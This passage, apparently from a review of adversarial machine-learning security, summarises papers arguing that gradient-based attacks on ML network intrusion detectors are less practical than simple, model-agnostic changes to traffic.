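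There is a stronger case for ignoring gradient attacks when attackers can neither see nor query the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers can do neither with network intrusion detectors, and that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks therefore bring little benefit. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it isn't independent evidence. It also considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model to be the most practical attacks on these detectors. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concludes that unsophisticated attacks are more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against.
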